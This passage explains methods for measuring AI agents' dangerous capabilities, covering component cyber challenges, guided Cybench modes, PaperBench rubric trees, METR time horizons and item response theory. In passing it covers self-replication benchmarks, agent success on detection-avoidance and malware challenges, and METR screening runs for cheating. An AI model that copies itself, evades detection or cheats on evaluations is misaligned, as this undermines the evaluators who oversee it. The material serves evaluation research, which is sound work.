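In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, a benchmark on the same subject as METR's 2023 tasks, to detect replication abilities as they emerge. When a benchmark tests each component ability separately, failure at an early step doesn't hide whether the agent could do the later ones.

For the Google DeepMind evaluation, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations, to cover the bottlenecks. In each challenge the agent had up to 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text. Experts sorted the challenges into four levels of difficulty. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, long since superseded, solved both of the simplest challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

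The evaluators also reported success by skill. The agent solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection, 30% of those about writing malicious software, 11% of those about gathering information and 6% of those about exploiting software flaws. The main benefit of component tasks is that defenders can use such results to find the stages where AI already helps. But the percentages match small counts of 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, which add up to the reported 11 of 50. One more success would have doubled the score for exploiting flaws. The agent may also have scored higher on avoiding detection only because those challenges were easier.

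Component tasks are often the easiest to assemble because evaluators can borrow existing challenges, and the tasks are short enough to run many times. But borrowed challenges may not test the right ability. Gekker and colleagues found that one hacking competition popular with evaluators includes general computer-science puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze, that have little to do with security.

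The more serious drawback is that the test no longer covers planning or joining the parts, and agents have much less need to recover from earlier mistakes. METR's 2023 agents had trouble with these things. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but they couldn't overcome the difficulties that came up during complex tasks. Some could delegate work to copies of themselves, but they frequently failed to pass on essential information such as account credentials. A component task normally supplies the credentials at the start, so it can't reveal that problem.

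### The same task with help

An evaluator can also keep the original task but make it easier by giving the agent a hint, asking it a series of guiding questions, or starting it at a later stage. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) did this with 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. In the unguided mode, the agent got the files and the goal, and either succeeded or failed. In the guided mode, it answered a sequence of questions that led towards the solution, and the last question was the original challenge.

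The guided mode gives two scores. The "subtask-guided" score counts only the last question, so it is comparable with the unguided score. The "subtask" score is the share of all the questions that the agent answers correctly. Three of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested led on one score each:

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
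| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

These scores are out of date as a measure of AI capability, but the comparison between the modes is still useful. Guidance helped surprisingly little, as the eight models together solved 31 of 320 challenges without it and 35 with it, and three models did worse with it. Each model had a single attempt, so some of these differences are probably noise. Guided agents also had five actions per question, compared with 15 for the whole challenge in the unguided mode, so a larger budget may explain part of the small gain.

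With three attempts and a more flexible command-line tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more, rising from 20.0% to 27.5%. The hardest challenge it solved without guidance had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, and the hardest it solved with guidance had taken 2 hours and 3 minutes. On the hardest challenge in the set, the questions pointed to the technique needed, but no model could carry it out. Hints can therefore show whether an agent fails because it doesn't know what to do or because it can't do it.

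Guiding questions can also reveal more than their author intended. In one challenge, GPT-4o wrongly answered a question about which file contained a flaw, but the next question named that file. GPT-4o then answered all the remaining questions correctly and solved the challenge. Its four correct answers out of five don't show that it could have found the flaw by itself.

Most of the effort in building the tasks goes into writing questions that have checkable answers and lead to the solution. Zhang and colleagues also added a working solution to each challenge to verify that it was solvable. The guided mode leaves much of the planning untested, because the order of the questions gives the model a plan.

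Starting the agent from a later stage reveals less of the plan but replaces the agent's earlier work with a correct version, which can raise its score substantially. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from ChainSWE, a benchmark of software bugs arranged in chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each bug from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. These are averages per bug, so the drop isn't caused by requiring agents to get the whole chain right. Nearly half of the failures on later bugs (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix when starting from correct code.

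### A tree of graded requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can replicate AI research, divides a task much more finely. Agents receive 20 machine-learning papers and must write from scratch all the code needed to reproduce each paper's results. OpenAI built the benchmark partly to measure how well AI systems can work on their own.

Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The top node requires the agent to have reproduced the paper's main contributions. The levels below split this into separate contributions, then more specific outcomes, and finally "leaves" that a grader can pass or fail. Each of the 8,316 leaves across the 20 trees checks whether the agent has written the right code, whether the code has run, or whether the results match those in the paper. The agent never sees the rubric, so it still has to work out for itself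 what to do.

Every requirement has a weight that reflects its importance relative to the others under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and this calculation continues up to the top. Suppose a paper has a main result with weight 3 and a minor result with weight 1. Under the main result are three leaves:

- The code is correct (weight 1).
- The code has run (weight 1).
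- The result matches the paper (weight 2).

If an agent passes the first two leaves and fails the third, it scores 2/4, or 50%, on the main result. If it also fully reproduces the minor result, its total is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%)/4 = 62.5%, even though it hasn't reproduced the main result.

A perfect score at the top means the agent has met every requirement, but a lower score doesn't measure how far it still has to go. The weights reflect importance, not difficulty, so the missing 37.5% in the example could take an hour or be beyond the agent altogether. Averaging also lets success on one branch make up for failure on another, which is wrong for a dangerous goal that needs both. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) scores long command-line tasks by a weighted average over a single level of subtasks. It allows extra weight on the final goal, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

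The best agent in the main PaperBench experiment, in the spring of 2025, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people with doctoral-level training in machine learning scored 41.4%, counting the best of three attempts, after 48 hours of work. The detailed scoring also showed that o1 started faster than the people but made little progress after the first hour, and that they overtook it after about a day.

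Each of these detailed rubrics took several weeks to prepare and needed help from one of the paper's original authors. An expert needs tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model as the judge, at about $66 per attempt. The model agreed with expert graders on about 83% of pass/fail decisions. They also made a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, without running it. On that version o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark, and the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. Scores on the requirements that are cheapest to check may therefore be poor predictors of scores on the others.

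### How fine to cut

*OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 checkpoints per task. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which has agents replicate social science findings, has about 80 per study, and *PaperBench* has more than 400 leaves per paper. In *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues kept dividing each requirement until an expert could check it in less than 15 minutes. That rule is sensible for grading, but it doesn't produce tasks of a useful difficulty for the agent.

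A hypothetical data-recovery job shows what changes when a task is split into larger or smaller pieces. A company's order database is damaged, and the agent must rebuild it so that every order appears exactly once. The agent has a backup from three days earlier, an incomplete log of later changes and a folder of invoices. The invoices and the log use different time zones, so some orders appear under two dates.

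The evaluator could set this as one task, or as four: restore the backup, apply the log, fill the remaining gaps from the invoices, and remove duplicates. A finer cut would give forty small operations, each with an exact instruction. Two agents might then have these average success rates:

| Cut | What the agent gets | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The files and the final goal | 0% | 5% |
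| Four tasks | Correct work from the earlier stages and the goal of this one | 40% | 70% |
| Forty tasks | An exact instruction for each operation | 96% | 98% |

Both agents score near the floor on the single task and near the ceiling on the forty operations. The forty operations also remove the hardest part of the job, which is noticing that the invoices and the log use different time zones. One operation tells the agent to convert the invoice times to the log's time zone, which any competent agent can do once told. In the four-task version, the agent still has to notice the difference itself, as long as the last task asks only for each order to appear once. If the evaluator adds "watch out for time zones", the task stays the same size but no longer tests whether the agent would notice the difference without help.

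Even one of the four stages can take a lot of work. An example protocol that METR published later includes a similar task, finding possible duplicates in payment records while accounting for past exchange rates and every time-zone complication. The protocol lists it among tasks that take a person 16 to 64 hours. If both agents scored zero on a stage like that, the evaluator would need to divide it further but could leave the other three unchanged.

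The evaluator could also run the whole job and check the final database for the results of all four stages. This keeps the plan hidden and tests whether the agent can combine the stages. But an agent that restores the wrong backup might fail every check, even if it is good at removing duplicates, so testing each stage separately would still add information.

Splitting some parts of a task into more steps than others can also distort a combined score. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a study of web agents that gather and present information, defines one partial score that averages over checkpoints and another that counts the steps inside them. If one checkpoint has nine steps and another has one, an agent that completes only the nine steps scores 50% by the first method and 90% by the second.

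The number of pieces also doesn't measure how long or difficult a job is. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renamings in a program with a database change that forces matching changes in every layer above it. The renaming has more pieces, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, whereas each piece of the database change depends on the one before. They recommend defining a stage by a condition its result must meet rather than by a number of actions, since a single command can alter hundreds of files. They also recommend reporting the length of the longest chain of dependent stages alongside the number of stages.

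Gekker and colleagues recommend combining tasks of different sizes in most cases. For the data-recovery job, the single task is worth keeping even while agents score zero on it, because no other version tests the whole plan. Evaluators can use the four stages to track progress in the meantime. The forty operations are mainly useful when an agent fails a stage, for finding out whether it lacked a basic skill or failed to identify what the stage required.

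## Rating difficulty by human time and expert judgement

After splitting a goal into tasks, evaluators have to find out how hard each task is. The usual measure is how long a skilled person takes to do it. Evaluators can measure this time before any agent has succeeded, and it lets them compare very different tasks in a familiar unit.

METR has taken this approach furthest. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on most of a suite of 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expressed agents' abilities in terms of those times. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics processor, takes eight hours. METR enlarged the suite to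 228 tasks in January 2026.

### Timing people

Most of the people METR times are contractors who work professionally in the task's field and have about five years of experience on average. They use the same software environment as the agents, generally with the same instructions and tools, but on most tasks they aren't allowed to use AI. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. METR's own employees did the 66 shortest tasks in a special web application, because the contractors' setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each timing.

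The contractors know the field but not the particular project, which slows them down a lot. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest, but worse than the maintainers' times would. The ratio is rough because there were only five issues, but it explains why METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

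METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 timed attempts on the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues argue that many failures had causes that don't apply to agents, such as boredom or missing expertise. The payment scheme also encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. But ignoring failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest drop out. This matters most for long tasks, where the success rate is often below half. When Kwa and colleagues rated the contractors by the same method as the agents, the contractors' time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay them for up to 8 hours per task.

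METR averages the successful times with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours, and a fourth gives up after 6. The task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours, whereas an ordinary average of the three would be 3.7 hours. The fourth attempt isn't counted, although it suggests the task would have taken that person more than 6 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times tend to differ by multiples and because it better predicts agents' success. In a January post on the method's limits, METR (2026) says the ordinary average would raise task lengths by about 25%.

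If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, evaluators estimate how long it would take a human. They may draw on informal test runs, similar tasks or an expert's opinion. *Think Fast* (2026) describes the estimates for HCAST, the largest part of METR's suite, as forecasts by each task's creator. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks in the current suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead predicts human times from agents' results.

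Both kinds of rating are noisy. METR (2026) examined the noise by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. A task estimated at two hours could therefore easily be a 30-minute task or an 8-hour one. Timing several people helps, since their errors partly cancel.

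A few tasks have no natural finishing point. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems within the suite, people have eight hours to get the best result they can. METR rates all of these tasks at eight hours, and an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### From human times to a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the agent completes half the time. It isn't how long the agent can work, since agents are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do. METR calculates it in four steps:

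1. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight.
2. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, using a threshold for tasks with a continuous score.
3. A logistic regression fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

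If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The regression fits h and β to make the agent's results as likely as possible. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β measures how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm on the right, doubling a task's length changes the odds by the same factor whether the task takes two minutes or two hours.

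In a simplified example, an agent attempts tasks of three lengths:

| Human time | Success rate | Odds of success | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 1/4 | −1.39 |

Each time the task gets four times as long, the log odds fall by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. The slope β is therefore 1, and the 50% horizon h is one hour. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes. Another agent with the same one-hour horizon but a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of only 6 minutes. It would succeed on about 30% of four-hour tasks, and would be more reliable than the first agent on tasks longer than an hour but less reliable on shorter ones.

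Real results don't fall exactly on a curve, so the weight given to each task can affect the horizon. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the weight of a single task in a family of its own, rather than 16 times. METR also checks runs for cheating, and the horizon can depend on how it scores the runs with cheating.

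A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than human time determined most of these outcomes.

### The latest horizons and the March correction

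METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models when it enlarged the suite in January. The ranges in the table below are 95% confidence intervals, which METR gets by randomly resampling families, tasks and runs from its data many times and refitting the curve each time.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
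| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

These values predate a March 2026 correction. The original calculation penalized steep curves, a common way to keep fitted values from becoming extreme. The penalty made the curves flatter than the results justified, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered 80% horizons generally. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the values in the bottom rows of the table are probably somewhat too high.

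With the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, shorter by a factor of about 10, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found a factor of 4 to 6 for earlier models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the last model on the chart.

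The growth of horizons over time is easier to establish than the horizon of any one model. If everyone METR timed had been twice as slow as a typical professional, every measured horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. This partly answers Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which objected that METR had timed a small and biased sample of its peers. An accurate doubling time doesn't help an evaluator whose danger threshold is a particular horizon, because doubling a model's measured horizon could put it over the threshold. If the errors are larger for long tasks, the estimated growth would be wrong too.

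The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Since 2023, horizons have doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, though the confidence intervals overlap. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

### Where the method runs out of tasks

The horizon is least certain for the most capable agents because there are few long tasks, and people have been timed on even fewer. In January 2026, METR's suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and only 5 of those had measured human times. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

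The earlier suite also had few tasks at some shorter lengths. *How to Game the METR Plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. Improvement on a handful of tasks could therefore shift a model's horizon noticeably.

METR's March analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a time-horizon estimate can depend heavily on a few results. Four of the five RE-Bench tasks, all of them public, gave the model a large advantage over its predecessor. Without the suite's public tasks, the model's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of these tasks, and METR thought the high scores seemed legitimate. The model seems particularly good at optimisation problems, such as those in RE-Bench.

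Results on very short tasks can also affect the horizon, and better results can lower it. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Like other models, Opus 4.6 occasionally fails at trivial tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by being flatter everywhere. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and the few tasks above 16 hours provide little evidence to correct it. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner.

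Errors in the task lengths probably push the longest horizons up too. The tasks rated longest are likely to include many overestimates, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam are likely to have been lucky. When METR tried to correct for this statistically, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 25% to 40% with METR's standard curve, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Capping every task's length at 8 hours reduced recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

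AISI has similar problems with its cybersecurity tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the published horizons therefore understate what the models can do.

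Longer tasks would help for a while, but timing people on them is slow and expensive, and some tasks may have no useful human time. In a later review of ways to compare agents with people, METR considers measuring the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. This measure has no finite value if the agent matches or beats the person at every budget. Comparing the cost of reaching the same result would still work, though it measures efficiency as much as ability.

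### First solves, expert grades and time bands

Evaluators can get human times from public hacking competitions without paying for them. Many competitions record the first-solve time, or "first blood", which is the time the fastest participant or team took to solve a challenge. Zhang and colleagues used first-solve times as the human times for their challenges.

A first-solve time is the fastest time among all the teams in a competition, so it depends on how many teams enter. If each team independently has a 1% chance of solving a challenge within half an hour, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten teams and almost 100% with a thousand. The same challenge could therefore look much easier just because more teams entered. This makes first-solve times better for ranking challenges within a competition than for comparing challenges from different ones, and they shouldn't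 go on the same scale as METR's contractor times without some adjustment.

The training platform Hack The Box instead rates a challenge by the median participant's time from first opening the files to submitting the answer, according to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). This measure depends less on one exceptional team, but the participants range from casual players to professionals. An evaluator who wants expert times has to decide how far down the leaderboard to go, and that choice changes the estimated horizon.

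Evaluators can also use human times to compare speed. *CAI* (2025), a paper about a cybersecurity agent, divides the agent's time on a challenge by the first-solve time. For challenges the agent solved, this ratio shows whether it beat the fastest person, but not how hard a challenge it can solve. Agents are often quick even when they fail. In the guided version of Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o spent about 171 minutes in total on the 40 challenges and solved only a few.

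An expert can also rate a task without timing anyone. AISI has graded cyber tasks by the skill level they require, from apprentice to expert, and Google DeepMind sorted the challenges in the evaluation described above into four levels of difficulty. Grades take little work to produce and can cover tasks that would take a person weeks. However, they only rank tasks and don't show whether the gap between the second and third levels is as large as the gap between the third and fourth, so an evaluator can't draw a trend through them as METR does with hours. They also depend on the expert's view of what is hard for people, which may not match what is hard for agents.

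Time bands fall between grades and measured times. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software, annotators sorted tasks into coarse bands by estimating how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were too short for contractors, especially on the easiest tasks. This error made weaker models' horizons too short, so growth looked too fast. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. Misjudging how long easy tasks take may therefore account for much of an apparent acceleration.

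### Whether human difficulty predicts agent difficulty

All of these scales assume that tasks which are hard for people are also hard for agents. This is broadly true on METR's suite, where Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across models. But the suite's tasks take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours, and almost any reasonable measure of difficulty would distinguish tasks that far apart. Evaluators have more need to know whether human time predicts the difference in difficulty for agents between a 10-minute task and a 20-minute one.

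Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and comparing it with the human time. They fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time in that range did little to predict which tasks would be harder for an agent. The curve also predicted results on task families left out of the fitting better than METR's straight line did, although the differences on individual measures were sometimes small.

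As a result, equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian add that another flat stretch could appear among tasks longer than today's, and a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal it.

The flat stretch may be due to how people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An agent reads instructions almost instantly, so this time makes a task longer without making it harder for the agent.

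The match between human and agent difficulty looks weaker in computer use, where agents work through a screen, mouse and keyboard. In *OSWorld 2.0*, from June 2026, 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for people. For these agents, a long human time predicted failure more reliably than a short one predicted success. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of tasks with an expected human time under 45 minutes, and no agent completed any task above 163 minutes.

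Even the success rate on the shortest tasks is surprisingly low, considering that METR had given the slightly older Opus 4.6 a 12-hour horizon on software tasks. A year earlier, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had found a similar gap, with horizons for computer use about 50 times shorter than in other areas as of March 2025. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to about 14 minutes. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures in one analysis of the first OSWorld benchmark, but they can't be the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on a web benchmark that gave them the page's structure as text.

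Growth rates also differed, with the horizon doubling about every 3 months on mock competition mathematics and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Computer use was improving about as fast as the intellectual tasks but was roughly two years behind them. For video understanding, the time a task took humans was so weakly related to agents' success that a horizon had no clear meaning.

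Some mismatches depend on the kind of thinking a task requires. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which models an agent as having a constant chance of failure for each minute of human time, acknowledges that some spatial and physical problems are easy for people but not for AI systems, while AI systems quickly finish other work that would take people extremely long. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 factors that make them "messy", including whether the surroundings change during the work and whether resources are limited. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones.

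For a dangerous capability, a time horizon measured on ordinary software tasks is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on tasks that resemble the threat. An attack on a defended network is likely to be messier than METR's tasks, and it may involve screens, people or other things that agents handle badly. A 12-hour software horizon doesn't show that an agent could do 12 hours of such work, nor does a much shorter horizon on another kind of task rule it out. An evaluator has to time people on the relevant tasks and then check whether the tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents.

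## Rating difficulty from results with item response theory

An evaluator can also rate difficulty from the agents' results, without timing anyone. The simplest rating is the share of agents that fail a task. Like TPTP's ratings of theorem-proving problems, this share depends on which agents tried the task. If only strong agents attempt task X and only weak agents attempt task Y, X may have the higher success rate and still be harder.

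Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the ability of every agent and the difficulty of every task together. A failure by a strong agent raises a task's estimated difficulty more than a failure by a weak one. Exam designers use the same method to compare students who sat different versions of a test.

### The Rasch model

The simplest version of IRT, the Rasch model, gives each agent one number for its ability, θ, and each task one number for its difficulty, b. The agent's chance of success is

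p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

This is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. An agent with an ability 1 unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and an agent 3 units below it succeeds 5% of the time. In terms of odds, the formula becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b,

so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every task.

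METR's time-horizon curve has a similar form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the agent's ability and the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long people take, whereas IRT estimates it from the agents' successes and failures.

### Fitting three agents and three tasks

Suppose three agents each make ten attempts at each of three tasks, with these numbers of successes:

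| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 22 | 15 | 8 | 45 |

The maximum-likelihood fit is the set of abilities and difficulties that makes these results most probable. When every agent attempts every task equally often, the Rasch fit has a convenient property: the expected number of successes for each agent, and for each task, equals the actual total. An evaluator can therefore find it by trial and adjustment:

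1. Put agent B and task 2 at zero. Both have a success rate of exactly half, and the rest of the table is symmetrical around them.
2. Guess the other values from the log odds of the totals. For A this is log(8/22), or −1.0. By symmetry, C's ability is 1.0, and the difficulties of tasks 1 and 3 are −1.0 and 1.0.
3. Calculate the expected successes. A's chances would be 50%, 27% and 12%, which gives 8.9 successes in total. A had only 8.
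4. Move the values further apart and try again. At 1.25 instead of 1.0, A's chances are 50%, 22% and 8%, which gives 8.0. The other totals then match too.

The abilities of A, B and C are therefore −1.25, 0 and 1.25, and the difficulties of tasks 1, 2 and 3 have the same values. A never solved task 3, but the fit gives A an 8% chance per attempt because A sometimes solved the other tasks and the other agents sometimes solved task 3. At that rate, A would still fail all ten attempts 45% of the time. A's score of 0 out of 10 would, on its own, be consistent with any chance up to 26%.

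Putting B at zero was arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences unchanged, so it changes no prediction. The unit is arbitrary too. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten, and dividing θ − b by ten in the formula, gives the same chances. Epoch AI set the scale of its Capabilities Index, an IRT-based rating of AI models, by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It chose those numbers for convenience, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

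### How sharply a task separates agents

The Rasch model assumes that success rises with ability equally fast on every task. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and multiplies the difference by the task's discrimination, a:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − b).

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, which is its name for discrimination. Its index treats a whole benchmark like one task and uses the benchmark score in place of the chance of success:

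| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The number of points in the last row is 2.77, the increase in log odds from 20% to 80%, divided by the slope. The middle rows show that a single difficulty number doesn't fully rank two tasks, because ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one.

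On a task with high discrimination, success goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain over a small range of ability. In the *BRIDGE* study, METR's tasks had an average discrimination of 3.92, compared with 1.10 for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work that a language model graded. Random grading errors flatten the curve of success against ability, so they may explain part of that gap.

### When no agent has solved the task

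Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth task to the example and all three agents fail it ten times each. With the abilities held at the values above, the chance of all 30 failures is 11% if the task's difficulty is 3, 73% if it is 5, 96% if it is 7 and 99.8% if it is 10. The chance keeps rising with difficulty, so the maximum-likelihood difficulty of an unsolved task is infinite. For a task that every agent always solves, it is minus infinity.

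The 30 failures do support a lower bound of about 2.7 on task 4's difficulty, since they would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the task were easier than that. But this assumes task 4 has the same discrimination as the others. If it separates agents four times as sharply, the bound falls to about 1.5, only slightly above C's ability of 1.25, and a slightly better agent might solve the task half the time. The results can't show which case is true because no agent has solved the task.

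A Bayesian fit gets a finite answer by adding a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before anyone looks at the results. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero. The failures push the estimate up and the prior pulls it back down, so the answer depends on how wide the bell curve is:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable difficulty of task 4 | Agent C's predicted success rate |
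|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 19% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 7% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 1.6% |

All three rows use the same 30 failures, yet the best agent's predicted success rate varies twelvefold depending on the prior, which the evaluator chose before running anything. More failures would raise all three estimates but wouldn't show which prior was right.

The problem remains with a flat prior. Epoch AI treats all benchmark difficulties from −50 to 50 on its raw scale as equally likely in advance. The same prior on task 4 would leave almost everything from 7 to 50 equally plausible, and the average would be about 27, mainly because the range stops at 50. Epoch also changes any score of zero to 0.1%, because its formula can't handle exact zeros. If every model scored zero on a benchmark, this substitution would keep the benchmark's difficulty finite, but the estimate would be based on a conventional value of 0.1%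 that no model actually scored.

*BRIDGE* uses a hierarchical prior, which is more reasonable because the other tasks in the data determine its width. This prior assumes that the unsolved task comes from the same general population as the other tasks. An evaluator has reason to doubt that assumption if they added the task because it is much harder than the others.

Easier versions of the task can replace part of the assumption with evidence. Suppose that with a hint, A, B and C solve task 4 in 0, 2 and 5 of ten attempts. The hinted version then has a difficulty of about 1.5. If removing similar hints raised the difficulty of other tasks by 1 to 3 units, the full version of task 4 probably has a difficulty between 2.5 and 4.5, and the failures on the full version make the bottom of that range unlikely. C's chance of solving it would be roughly 4% to 19%. That range is still wide, but it no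 longer depends mainly on the prior.

This works only if the hint's effect on other tasks carries over to task 4. An evaluator can measure that effect only on tasks that agents have solved both with and without the hint, and those are likely to be easier. Hints also vary in how much they help. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o solved more challenges with guidance, but three other models solved fewer. A series of versions with progressively weaker hints is safer than one large jump, because each step relies less on the assumed gap.

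### From difficulty to human time

*BRIDGE*, published in February 2026, gives IRT difficulties a meaningful unit by converting them into human completion times. The method has three steps:

1. Fit the two-parameter model to agents' results on five benchmarks together, including METR's older set of 170 tasks. If an agent attempted one of METR's tasks several times, count it as solved if at least half the attempts succeeded.
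2. Fit a straight line between the difficulty of METR's tasks and the logarithm of their human times.
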